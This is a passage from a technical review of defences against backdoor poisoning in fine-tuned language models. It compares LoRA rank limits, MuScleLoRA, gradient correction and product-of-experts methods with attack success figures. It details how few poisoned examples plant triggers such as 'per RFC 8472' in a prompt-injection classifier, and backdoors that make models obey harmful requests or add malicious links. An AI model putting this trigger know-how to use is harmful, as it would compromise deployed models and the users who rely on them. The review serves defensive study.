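Zhu and colleagues also compared their controls with four detection methods, including ONION, which they adapted to clean the training data. Their controls gave a lower ASR than all four methods on every trigger. For the sentence trigger the ASR was 42.21%, against 87.61% for the best detection method, and for the style trigger it was 42.21% against 80.48%. The comparison slightly favors the controls because the sentence result comes from a bottleneck of 1 and the style result from a learning rate of 0.0000005, and a defender who doesn't know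 the trigger can't choose the better control for it. But even with a bottleneck of 1, the ASR for the style trigger was 60.86%, still lower than with any of the detection methods. None of these figures has error bars.

An attacker can also recover some of the lost attack success by adding more poison. With a bottleneck of 1, increasing the poison ratio from 2.5% to 12.5% raised the ASR for word triggers only from 10.20% to 14.47%. Extra poison helped the syntactic trigger far more.

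### Why low rank might protect by itself

Plain LoRA is far more common in fine-tuning than a special generator. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that plain LoRA trades some resistance to untargeted poisoning for better resistance to backdoors, compared with full fine-tuning.

Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how far training on one input affects the model's answer to another. For inputs x and x′ it is

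K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

where ∇F(x) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its trainable weights. If K is large, a step that changes the answer to x also changes the answer to x′. If it is zero, the model can learn the two answers independently. An attacker planting a backdoor wants independence, because the model has to call a review positive and the same review with "cf" negative. An attacker who flips labels at random wants the opposite, since a wrong label does most harm when it spoils the answers to many clean inputs.

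Now compare full fine-tuning and LoRA at a single layer. Let h and h′ be the vectors that reach the layer from the two inputs. Training the layer's weight matrix contributes h · h′ to the kernel. In LoRA the matrix B starts at zero, so at the outset only A matters, and the contribution is h · (AᵀA)h′. The difference between them is

K_LoRA − K_full = h · (AᵀA − I)h′

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of AᵀA measure how strongly LoRA's kernel counts each direction in the layer's input. In BERT-large, a layer's input has 1,024 dimensions. Full fine-tuning counts all 1,024 directions with a strength of 1. LoRA at rank 8 counts 8 of them, each with a strength of about 1/3 under the standard initialisation, and ignores the other 1,016. With full rank and an initial variance three times the standard one, the two kernels would coincide, which is why Liang and colleagues single out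 rank and initialisation as the settings that matter.

They also prove that LoRA's kernel has lower Fisher information and lower entropy, two measures of how many ways training can change the model. They infer that a trigger has less room to change it. A rough calculation makes the inference plausible. Two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions, which makes them almost perpendicular, and 0.35 in 8 dimensions. So under LoRA, the trigger's gradient will usually overlap with gradients from clean reviews, and training on those reviews will keep disturbing the backdoor. The same overlap should make flipped labels more harmful.

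The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, whose kernel stays fixed during training. Liang and colleagues first assume that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer, then extend the proof to all layers. They cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model with prompts comes close to the fixed-kernel regime.

Two other gaps seem more serious. First, the formula leaves out LoRA's scaling factor, s = α/r, which enters the kernel squared. The experiments used α = 16 and r = 8, so s = 2 and the eight strengths become 4/3 instead of 1/3. In those directions LoRA's kernel is larger than that of full fine-tuning, and the theorem's condition no longer holds. Second, a uniformly smaller kernel only slows training, and a higher learning rate cancels that, so any lasting protection must come from the 1,016 missing directions. Liang and colleagues prove a result about the kernel's size, but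 their argument about backdoors depends on the angles between gradients, and they connect the two by intuition.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The experiments support the general direction of the theory. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on yes-or-no tasks from the GLUE collection, repeating each run five times. To create the backdoor, they appended a trigger, a short string of punctuation, to some training examples and changed the labels to 1. For untargeted poisoning, they flipped labels at random. They scored the backdoored models mainly by how often the models answered correctly when the trigger was present, so a higher score is better.

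LoRA resisted the backdoor up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on SST-2 and QQP (paired questions), but the two did about equally well on COLA (grammatical judgement). Both methods performed equally well on inputs without the trigger. Against flipped labels, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, slightly on SST-2 and more on QQP and QNLI (question answering), and the gap widened as the poison ratio rose.

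How much LoRA helps depends on the attack. With a style trigger, accuracy on triggered inputs was 85.51% for LoRA and 75.34% for full fine-tuning. With several triggers at once, it was 89.14% for LoRA and 82.91% for full fine-tuning. Both models stayed accurate in a clean-label attack, at 92.39% and 91.78% respectively, but when the trigger was in the instruction, their accuracy fell to 53.13% and 51.37%.

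The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA nearly vanished on a text generator. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on instructions of which 2% were poisoned, so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. Three attacks reached ASRs of 87% to 93% under full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% under LoRA. They count this as agreement with their theory, and the direction does agree, but a defence that lowers the ASR by two to six points and leaves it at 85% or more is of no practical use.

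### Rank, initialisation and the trade-off

When Liang and colleagues varied LoRA's rank from 4 to 512, results on clean data hardly changed. Raising the rank made the model more vulnerable to the backdoor but less vulnerable to flipped labels, which markedly reduced performance on SST-2 at ranks below 16. A defender who lowers the rank to keep out triggers therefore gives more influence to random label errors, which may come from careless annotators as well as attackers.

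The low-rank runs used a learning rate of 0.00003, ten times the rate used for the high-rank runs and full fine-tuning (0.000003), which complicates the comparison. If anything, this difference makes the backdoor finding more convincing, because the high-rank adapters learned the trigger better despite their lower rate. But it could be an alternative explanation for the flipped-label result, since the higher rate may have caused the low-rank adapters to fit more of the wrong labels.

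The result for flipped labels is also hard to reconcile with the argument for moderate fitting. The two-stage account came from research on mislabelled data, so a restricted adapter should resist label errors as well as triggers. Perhaps an adapter with enough capacity can memorise each mislabelled review separately without changing its other predictions, while a more restricted one has to compromise between right and wrong labels. If so, memorisation is partly useful, and restricting it does harm that can't be seen when all the labels outside the attack are correct.

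Initialisation mattered less. The theory predicts that starting LoRA's matrix A with smaller random values makes backdoors harder to learn and flipped labels more harmful. Liang and colleagues found the first effect but hardly any sign of the second, and suggest this is because the real kernel changes during training. Even the first effect is weak in some settings. With one common initialisation scheme and 0.15% poison, accuracy fell from 91.26% to 88.48% as the variance grew sixfold, but the 88.48% figure had a standard deviation of 6.42 points. With another scheme, accuracy fell by only half a point. They advise keeping the initial values small and setting the rank as low as the task allows.

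### How few examples a small adapter needs

Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that small adapters can hold a backdoor with very little difficulty, which makes low rank a weaker defence. Lelle trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label messages to a chatbot as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle in instructions. The training set combined 546 clean examples with a few injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and were labelled "benign".

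Ten such examples had no effect, but the average ASR was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19, 92% with 23 and 100% with 25. Training lasted 200 steps of 16 examples, so each poisoned example appeared only five or six times. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the backdoor. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, five examples gave an ASR of 58%, and 15 gave nearly 100%. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters was less predictable, with 25 examples producing a reliable backdoor in two runs out of three.

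Lelle assumes that the attacker trains the adapter and publishes it. Such an attacker would also choose the rank, so a user who downloads the adapter couldn't rely on it being low. But the training followed an ordinary recipe with no special loss, so the results also apply to a company that unknowingly trains its own LoRA on poisoned data.

Rank does matter for that company. With 25 poisoned examples, the average ASR was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy was between 95% and 97% at all three. Lelle used the same α at every rank, which gave the rank-8 adapters the largest scaling factor, so a smaller scaling factor can't explain their lower ASR. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports a similar trend in a code-writing model, with a coding style as the trigger. The attack made the model produce vulnerable code more often as the rank rose from 4 to 32.

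This protection is weak, however. By Lelle's figures, about 19 poisoned examples produce an ASR near 53% at rank 16, so halving the rank means the attacker needs roughly six more to reach the same rate. Lelle didn't try more than 25 at rank 8, but a few dozen would very likely make the backdoor reliable. Although the backdoor worked only half the time at rank 8, a simple statistic on the size of the adapters' weights still separated all three poisoned adapters from all three clean ones.

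It is also hard to choose one rank that protects against both backdoors and label errors. Below rank 16, Lelle's backdoor stopped being reliable, but label errors began to do more damage to BERT-large on SST-2. The models and tasks differ, so the shared threshold may be a coincidence, but these experiments don't point to a rank that is safe from both. Low rank can also be a disadvantage when the backdoor is already in the base model, because LoRA often fails to remove it (*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, 2026).

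Lelle's adapters suggest that limiting capacity has so little effect because a trigger can take very little capacity to learn. Lelle had expected a low-rank adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because that would be more compact than memorising the exact phrase. But with 50 poisoned examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned something even simpler, little more than the token "RFC". It responded to 96% of injections that began with another RFC reference in the same format, but to only 17% of those that cited a different authority, such as an ISO standard. The Llama model, trained on the same data, learned the word "per" instead, and even responded to "perfunctory", which begins with the same token under its tokeniser.

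A longer trigger built from common words offered no such shortcut, so the adapter learned a combination of several tokens, and the average ASR with 25 examples was 79% instead of 100%. A more complex trigger therefore makes a backdoor slower to learn, but the attacker chooses the trigger and has no reason to choose a complicated one.

### The retest on 8-billion-parameter models

In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared moderate fitting, which they call ModDef, with their own defence, which plants harmless triggers. They tested ModDef on Qwen-3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B against six attacks, with a poison ratio of 2%, or 5% for the syntactic trigger. On SST-2, most attacks still had a success rate above 84% with ModDef. The clearest exception was the rare-word trigger, at 31.80% on Qwen and 53.51% on LLaMA.

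Results varied more on the other two classification tasks, AG News and a set of customer reviews called CR. The table shows the ASR that remained on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Trigger | SST-2 | AG News | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 53.51% | 45.33% | 17.69% |
| Fixed sentence | 94.85% | 59.07% | 49.66% |
| Syntax | 91.34% | 94.00% | 85.27% |
| A prompt used as the trigger | 97.92% | 94.80% | 81.97% |
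| Several strings in different parts of the prompt | 97.81% | 70.13% | 37.76% |
| Several types of trigger on one example | 84.87% | 48.00% | 28.23% |

Without any defence, almost all of these figures were above 94%, so ModDef helped in some cases. It did not come close to the original result of 8.11%.

Part of the explanation may be that Zhao and colleagues tested a different method from the one Zhu and colleagues proposed. They describe ModDef in one sentence, as using low-rank adaptation to achieve moderate fitting, and give no rank, number of epochs or learning rate. If they used plain LoRA instead of a generator with a small bottleneck, they tested a method that Zhu and colleagues had already found inadequate. The attacks also succeeded almost every time against their undefended models, which they fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 16, and this suggests that plain LoRA offers little protection.

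A limit that doesn't visibly lower clean accuracy probably isn't restricting what the model can fit. On SST-2, ModDef's accuracy was about 95% to 96%, no lower on the whole than without a defence. In the original experiments, the settings that held back any trigger harder than a rare word lowered accuracy by one to four points. Where Zhao and colleagues recorded a large drop in accuracy, the ASR was low. With the rare-word trigger on CR, Qwen's accuracy fell from 92.65% to 81.97% and its ASR was 18.03%. But LLaMA reached almost the same ASR on that test while losing little more than one point of accuracy, so accuracy loss and ASR are only loosely related.

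The retest is also closer to the original results than it first appears. Zhu and colleagues found that their defense worked best against rare-word triggers, and they reported an ASR of 98.36% for the sentence trigger at a bottleneck of 4. An 8-billion-parameter model under a mild restriction shows the same ordering. The newer attacks, which use prompts or several strings as triggers, are harder tests, but the old sentence trigger also defeated ModDef on SST-2.

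Model size could matter in its own right. Souly and colleagues' argument that attacks get easier as models scale up doesn't apply to a fixed dataset such as SST-2, because it relies on larger models having larger training sets. Lelle's comparison is more relevant, since the larger Qwen model learned the same trigger from fewer examples. If Zhao and colleagues used the usual 6,920 training sentences, 2% poison amounts to about 138 examples, several times what Lelle's adapters needed. Yet a larger model presumably also needs less training to judge film reviews. There may still be a period when the model has learned the task but not the trigger, only earlier, perhaps within the first few dozen steps. In that case, settings copied from RoBERTa would train past it.

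The settings are the most likely cause, but knowing this doesn't help a defender much, because they have to choose the settings without being able to measure the ASR. The film-review company can measure only clean accuracy. For the sentence trigger, cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered the ASR from 99.89% to 35.20%, but the company would have seen only a four-point drop in accuracy, which would have given it good reason to go back to ten.

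## Adapters that favour the clean task: frequency scaling and gradient alignment

Limiting rank, epochs or learning rate hinders learning of both the task and the backdoor. Wu and colleagues designed MuScleLoRA (multi-scale low-rank adaptation) to make an adapter favour the task. It is the most developed adapter defence against poisoned fine-tuning data. The defender needs a clean base model, full control of training and about a hundred trusted examples. The film-review company could get these examples by labelling some reviews itself.

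MuScleLoRA combines plain LoRA in every attention layer, a set of scaling factors, and a correction to every gradient. Liang and colleagues found that plain LoRA resists backdoors too weakly to be a defence by itself.

### Scaling factors in one module

The scaling factors go into a single LoRA module, at the model's penultimate layer. In Wu and colleagues' notation, that layer computes

h = Wx + R(Lx ⊙ S)

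L and R are LoRA's thin matrices A and B under other names. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. For BERT-base, L reduces x to eight numbers, S multiplies them by 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 respectively, and R builds the correction from the results. The factors in S stay fixed during training.

The idea follows from Wu and colleagues' view that the model learns the task late because of the task's high-frequency detail. Scaling up a network's input makes the function it has to learn vary more slowly. For example, sin(8x) changes quickly with x, but a network that receives u = 8x only has to learn sin(u), which changes slowly with u. Wu and colleagues took this technique from networks that solve physical equations. They hoped it would make the task's fine distinctions easier to learn, so that the model would no longer learn the backdoor before the task.

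### Correcting each gradient with trusted examples

At each training step, the defender computes two gradients: g from a batch of the untrusted data, and g_c from a batch of trusted examples. The first formula replaces g with a vector that points along g_c, and the second mixes a little of g back in:

g_a = (|g · g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

ĝ = (1 − μ) g_a + μ g

Suppose the adapter has only two trainable weights, with g = (1, −2) and g_c = (1, 1). Then g · g_c = 1 − 2 = −1. The minus sign means that the two gradients conflict, so a step that lowers the loss on the untrusted batch would raise it on the trusted one. The absolute value is 1 and ‖g_c‖² is 2, which gives g_a = ½ × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). With μ = 0.1, the optimiser receives

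ĝ = 0.9 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.1 × (1, −2) = (0.55, 0.25)

An ordinary projection would keep the minus sign and give (−0.5, −0.5), which points directly against the trusted gradient, but the absolute value flips it. Oddly, this means that a batch in strong conflict with the trusted data produces a long step in the trusted direction, so g = (−3, −3) becomes (3, 3). A batch whose gradient is at right angles to g_c produces no aligned step. As long as μ is below 0.5, the mixed gradient never opposes the trusted one.

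Because a hundred examples are a narrow basis for learning a task, Wu and colleagues raise μ linearly from 0 at the start of training to a maximum, μ_max, at the end. The model follows only the trusted direction at first, when they expect the backdoor to form fastest, and later takes in more of the untrusted gradient to learn what the trusted examples don't cover. They set μ_max to 0.1 for BERT and RoBERTa.

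A maximum of 0.1 is less strict than it looks. The length of g_a is the length of g times the absolute value of the cosine between the two gradients, which can be small in models with many weights. If it is 0.1, the aligned part of ĝ is 0.09 times as long as g and the raw part is 0.1 times as long, so by the end of training the untrusted gradient would count for slightly more than the trusted one.

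### Results on classifiers

Wu and colleagues tested the method against the four standard triggers at a poison ratio of 10%. They trained BERT-base on SST-2, AG News, the hate-speech dataset HSOL, and Lingspam, a spam-detection dataset of long emails. They trained two larger models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2-7B, on SST-2 only. Each table cell gives the figure without a defence and then with MuScleLoRA. The trigger columns show the ASR, and clean accuracy is an average over the four attacks.

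| Model and dataset | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 94.6% → 12.9% | 99.9% → 19.0% | 93.5% → 25.1% | 77.2% → 33.2% | 91.3% → 87.2% |
| BERT-base, HSOL | 98.4% → 24.3% | 100% → 2.7% | 97.7% → 13.5% | 68.9% → 10.6% | 93.1% → 86.2% |
| BERT-base, Lingspam | 3.3% → 0% | 86.1% → 1.2% | 99.0% → 0.2% | 92.2% → 4.3% | 99.4% → 93.0% |
| BERT-base, AG News | 51.3% → 2.4% | 100% → 3.9% | 99.5% → 17.0% | 87.6% → 2.7% | 92.6% → 87.4% |
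| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 81.9% → 18.0% | 100% → 9.3% | 93.4% → 18.4% | 99.7% → 34.1% | 94.2% → 90.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 98.1% → 10.6% | 100% → 13.9% | 96.1% → 26.9% | 98.6% → 39.0% | 95.6% → 94.5% |

These results are much better than those from capacity limits alone, especially for the sentence trigger, which survived almost every such limit. Wu and colleagues also used one group of settings per model against all four attacks, as a defender who doesn't know the trigger must. The method lowers accuracy on BERT-base by four to seven percentage points. For a spam filter, a drop from 99.4% to 93.0% means more than eleven times as many mistakes.

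On SST-2, the method is weakest against style triggers, with an ASR of 33% to 39% on three of the models. CUBE, a filter that looks for poisoned examples as outliers among the model's internal representations, did better on BERT-base, where it reduced the style trigger's ASR to 22.4% and kept accuracy at 90.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a style backdoor has a higher frequency than the others, so the scaling may help the model learn it. But with RoBERTa-large, the style trigger's ASR on SST-2 was only 12.4%, slightly lower than the sentence trigger's.

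### What each part contributes

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. The table shows Wu and colleagues' ablation results on BERT-base, averaged over the four triggers.

| Parts used | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: clean accuracy | AG News: ASR | AG News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | 91.3% | 91.3% | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| Alignment only | 86.8% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 92.8% |
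| LoRA only | 68.0% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 89.0% |
| LoRA and scaling | 52.4% | 87.4% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| LoRA and alignment | 32.4% | 82.1% | 4.4% | 85.0% |
| All three | 22.6% | 87.2% | 6.5% | 87.4% |

Adding alignment to LoRA cuts the ASR by 36 points on SST-2 and by 65 on AG News. Adding scaling instead cuts it by 16 and 2 points, respectively. Most of the protection therefore comes from the trusted examples, and scaling mainly recovers accuracy lost to alignment. RoBERTa-large shows the same pattern on SST-2, where LoRA with alignment leaves an average ASR of 15.5% and LoRA with scaling leaves 50.0%.

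Alignment had almost no effect under full fine-tuning, which is surprising if it accounts for most of the method's benefit. The small share of raw gradient may be responsible. For example, trusted reviews don't contain the trigger word "cf", so their gradient for its embedding is zero, and only the raw part, μg, updates it. If the optimiser is Adam, it largely cancels the small factor μ, so the embedding changes at nearly full speed. LoRA prevents this by freezing the embeddings. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a run of full fine-tuning with μ_max = 0 would.

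### Is the frequency explanation needed?

The mathematics of the scaled module gives reason for doubt. Written out, its correction to the weights is

ΔW = s₁R₁L₁ + s₂R₂L₂ + …

where Rᵢ is a column of R, Lᵢ is a row of L and sᵢ is an entry in S. Training can make both matrices whatever it likes, so multiplying the row Lᵢ by sᵢ gives the same correction with no scaling factors at all. S therefore adds nothing that the module can represent and takes nothing away. The trick with sin(8x) needs a nonlinear function after the scaling that can't simply absorb it, and here the next step is the trainable matrix R.

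The scaling changes how quickly the module learns. When a training step alters an entry in Rᵢ, the correction changes sᵢ times as much as it would without S. With Adam, a component whose factor is 28 moves about 28 times as fast as an unscaled one. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate that is low for an adapter, and their plain LoRA runs lost two to four points of accuracy, which suggests those runs learned too slowly. The scaling may therefore help mostly by speeding up one important module.

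A higher learning rate doesn't explain all the results. On SST-2, scaling without alignment lowered both the ASR and clean accuracy with BERT-base, whereas faster learning should have raised both. With RoBERTa-base, it raised accuracy a little and lowered the average ASR from 48.9% to 44.8%. Unequal learning speeds may slightly favour the clean task. Wu and colleagues' frequency plots show that the clean task converges faster with scaling, but this would happen under either explanation. No one has yet tested LoRA with alignment and a higher learning rate in the penultimate module. Until someone does, the trusted examples are best regarded as the main reason the method works, and the frequency account as the idea that led to it.

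The doubt matters in practice because the right factors differ from model to model. They go up to 28 for BERT-base, 16 for RoBERTa-base, 9 for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and 4 for Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that finding them requires trial training, and on BERT-large both accuracy and ASR fluctuated with the choice of factors. The film-review company could tune S only for accuracy.

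### The large models followed only the trusted examples

For GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, Wu and colleagues set μ_max to 0 and used 128 trusted examples. This setting removes the raw gradient, so the optimiser receives only the trusted gradient, multiplied by a positive number. The 6,920 reviews in the poisoned training set could therefore affect only the length of each step. If trusted batches were as large as untrusted ones (16 examples), the model would see each trusted review about 270 times in five passes over the poisoned training set.

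The results for these models therefore look like those of few-shot training on clean data. A model trained this way cannot learn the attacker's trigger, so its low ASR is little evidence of resistance to poison. Llama-2-7B probably needed little training to recognise a favourable film review, which would explain how it reached 94.5% accuracy. Wu and colleagues didn't include the obvious control, which is to train on the 128 trusted reviews and discard the rest. If that model did as well, the company would have no reason to use the untrusted data.

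The 39.0% ASR for the style trigger on Llama-2-7B therefore probably comes from ordinary errors on reviews whose sentiment the rewriting made less clear. It can hardly come from a backdoor learned from the poisoned reviews. Ordinary errors could also explain the word trigger's 10.6% ASR. The model misclassified 5.4% of the clean test reviews, and about half of the test reviews are negative. If nearly all its mistakes were negative reviews labelled positive, they alone would produce an ASR of almost 11%.

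### How good the trusted examples have to be

Wu and colleagues took their trusted examples from the validation set, which was clean and closely matched the task. Using more of these examples raised accuracy and lowered the ASR. To test whether the close match mattered, they replaced the examples with IMDB reviews, which are also about films but are whole paragraphs long. They describe the impact as subtle, which is fair for BERT-base, where no ASR rose by more than about two points. On BERT-large, however, the ASR rose from 17.5% to 30.2% for the syntactic trigger and from 21.2% to 33.9% for the style trigger, while it fell from 27.3% to 20.7% for the sentence trigger.

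A company that draws its trusted examples from the poisoned collection will include some poisoned ones. If 10% of the collection is poisoned, about ten of 96 reviews would contain the trigger. Careful relabelling should make those ten harmless and perhaps useful, since a glowing review that contains "cf" and is labelled "positive" teaches the model to ignore "cf". In a clean-label attack, the labels are already right, so relabelling would change nothing and the trigger would influence the trusted gradient.

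### Text generation and independent re-tests

The original experiments covered only classification. Later the same year, members of the same group tested MuScleLoRA on question answering, where a hundred trusted examples can cover only a small fraction of the facts. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four datasets at a 10% poisoning rate. The backdoor made the model add an invitation to click a malicious link after its answer. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, and a composite trigger that needs one word in each of two parts of the prompt. The table gives MuScleLoRA's range across the three attacks.

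| Dataset | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after clean fine-tuning | Accuracy with MuScleLoRA | ASR with MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 29.3% | 46.4% | 22.3–23.2% | 0.1–1.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 54.8% | 63.7% | 39.0–39.9% | 0–0.1% |
| NQ | 59.6% | 74.4% | 64.7–66.3% | 11.9–82.7% |
| CoQA | 64.7% | 72.7% | 61.9–63.1% | 71.9–85.5% |

On the first two datasets, which give the model a question and no supporting passage, the backdoor disappeared but the model performed worse than it had before fine-tuning. On NQ and CoQA, which supply a passage, the backdoor mostly survived, and accuracy improved only on NQ. Results were similar on Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama. Training on CoQA took 849 minutes instead of 252.

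The failures on NQ and CoQA can't be ordinary errors, because models don't add malicious links by accident, and clean trusted examples couldn't have taught them to. These runs presumably let some of the raw gradient through, unlike the earlier Llama-2-7B runs on film reviews. If so, they are the better test of whether alignment can restrain a large model that learns from poisoned data, and alignment failed to do so in these runs.

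*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports milder results for MuScleLoRA on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with backdoors that made the models refuse requests or slant the sentiment of their answers. MuScleLoRA lowered the ASR from between 86% and 99% to between 14% and 22%, but clean accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points. Jin and colleagues' own method, which realigns suspicious attention heads and then fine-tunes on a few clean samples, left about the same average ASR and lowered accuracy by less than five points. MuScleLoRA damaged clean performance in both re-tests, but the results differ on whether it stops the backdoor. The re-tests used different tasks and perhaps different settings, so neither result can be assumed to hold for text generation in general.

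In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues independently re-tested MuScleLoRA in a setting similar to its original evaluation. They trained BERT-base on SST-2, HSOL and AG News with a 20% poison ratio, twice the original. Averaged over the twelve combinations of dataset and trigger, MuScleLoRA lowered the ASR from 93.3% to 28.0% and reduced accuracy by 4.7 points. It ranked second of the five defences compared, behind their own, which uses a large language model to reconstruct the trigger.

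That average includes two complete failures, both on AG News. The ASR was 99.96% for the sentence trigger and 97.3% for the syntactic trigger, against 3.9% and 17.0% in the original paper. The word and style triggers stayed at about 2% and 3%. Doubling the poison may have caused the failures, since the raw gradient still carries up to a tenth of its usual weight late in training, and that share is more dangerous with twice as much poison. But on SST-2 the same doubling raised the ASR by only 4 to 16 points. Whatever the cause, a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have told the two failures from the two successes, because clean accuracy was about 88% in all four AG News runs.

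### Later work on the same ideas

A similar gradient correction is used against harmful fine-tuning data, which can undo a model's safety training without a trigger. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) compares the user's gradient with one from 100 trusted safety examples. When the two conflict, it removes only the conflicting component of the user's gradient and then adds the trusted gradient. With the numbers used above, the user's gradient (1, −2) becomes (1.5, −1.5), and adding the trusted gradient (1, 1) gives (2.5, −0.5). MuScleLoRA with μ = 0 would give (0.5, 0.5), discarding the component of the user's gradient at right angles to the trusted direction.

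The gentler correction cut the average share of unsafe answers from 49.4% to 4.0% on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with 5% to 25% harmful examples in the data. Accuracy on the user's task fell by only 0.6 points. This correction may not work against backdoors. Harmful examples conflict directly with examples of refusal, but an example with a trigger need not conflict with trusted examples that lack it, and the correction leaves whatever doesn't conflict unchanged. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of only −0.16 between the two gradients even when all the user's data was harmful.

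Other recent work uses trusted data after training instead of during it. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a way to repair suspect adapters trained by someone else. The defender uses a trusted base model, a little task data and some malicious prompts to estimate, for each layer, the direction in the model's internal representations that goes with refusing a request. The method then steers the adapted model's later layers back towards the base model's version of that direction. This suits a user who has downloaded an adapter, but not the film-review company, which trains its own.

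Wu and colleagues, from the group that developed MuScleLoRA, have since moved to filtering. In their question-answering experiments, they computed a gradient for each training example, converted it into frequency components, sorted the examples into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. This left an ASR of 0% on Llama-2-7B in all twelve tests, usually with accuracy close to that of an undefended model, and needed no trusted examples. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) dropped the clustering and the frequency conversion in *GradSentry*. They score each example by how evenly its gradient spreads over different directions, and also report an ASR of 0% in every test, including four with a Biblical style trigger. They didn't compare their method with MuScleLoRA.

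However, the tests favoured the filters. In both sets of experiments, every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link, and a long identical ending should give the poisoned examples unusually similar gradients. An attack that only flips the label on a film review gives the filters much less to detect.

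## Auxiliary models that absorb the backdoor during training

MuScleLoRA needs about a hundred trusted reviews. A company that has none could instead train two models on the poisoned collection. The weak model can learn little beyond "cf means negative", and the main model learns mostly what the weak one can't. After training, the company discards the weak model and deploys the main one.

The idea comes from research on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have little to do with the task. If a set of film reviews contains hundreds of complaints about one bad sequel, the film's title predicts "negative", and a model may learn the title instead of the complaints. A backdoor is a deliberately planted shortcut, and the defence relies on the weak model learning the trigger more easily than the task, as the layer probes of Tang and colleagues suggest it will.

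### One poisoned review in a product of experts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, proposed the method DPoE, short for denoised product of experts. Its weak model, the "trigger-only model", consists of the first few layers of the main model's architecture and a classifier. For each training example, the main model gives every label a probability p, and the trigger-only model gives it a probability b. DPoE combines them:

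p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

This amounts to multiplying p by b to the power β for each label, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. The constant β sets how much the weak model counts. Training updates both models to raise the combined probability of the given label.

Take a glowing review that contains "cf" and carries the label "negative". Early in training, the main model is undecided and gives "negative" a probability of 0.5, while the trigger-only model has already learned the trigger and gives it 0.99. With β = 1, the combined probability is

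(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

The gradient at the main model's output is proportional to 1 − p̂, the part of the label that the two models together don't yet predict. In ordinary training, 1 − p̂ would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Here it is 0.01, a fiftieth of that, so the main model hardly learns from this review.

The same calculation for other reviews, with the main model still undecided, gives the following.

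| Training example | b for the given label | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with DPoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, and the weak model has learned the trigger | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Clean and easy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Clean, and the weak model is undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned, but the weak model has missed the trigger | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The last row is worrying because a weak model that detects the praise but not the trigger will assign a low probability to "negative". The poisoned review then influences the main model's training almost twice as much as it would without any defence.

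Protection also weakens as the main model gets better at its task. Once the praise leads it to give "negative" a probability of only 0.05, the combined probability in the example drops to 0.84. The gradient is then 0.16, about a sixth of the ordinary 0.95, up from a fiftieth. Setting β to 2 would reduce it to 0.002, and a more confident trigger-only model would also lower it. In theory, then, β matters a good deal, but Liu and colleagues found that results on one dataset changed only slightly within a reasonable range of values.

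### Wrong labels and no clean data to test on

The examples that contain an accidental shortcut usually have correct labels, so it does no harm if the main model learns a little from them. Poisoned examples have wrong labels, and whatever the main model still learns from them is a mistake. The "denoised" part of DPoE adds one of four standard remedies for unreliable labels:

- R-Drop runs the main model twice on each example, with different units randomly switched off, and penalises any difference between the two predictions.
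- Label smoothing trains towards a softened label instead of complete certainty.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss that treats the model's own prediction as the reference.
- Re-weighting gives less weight to examples that the trigger-only model predicts confidently.

None of the four methods was best in every case. They mainly improved clean accuracy. On OffensEval, a collection of tweets labelled offensive or not, R-Drop raised clean accuracy from 81.72% to 84.87% under a word-trigger attack.

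The defender still has to choose β and the number of layers in the weak, trigger-only model, but can't measure ASR without knowing the trigger. So Liu and colleagues build a substitute test set from the training data. After a training run, they collect the examples whose given label gets a very high probability from the trigger-only model (1.0, for instance) and a low one from the main model (below 0.2), and treat these as poisoned. They treat examples with the opposite pattern as clean. With good settings, the main model's predictions differ from the given labels in the first group and match them in the second.

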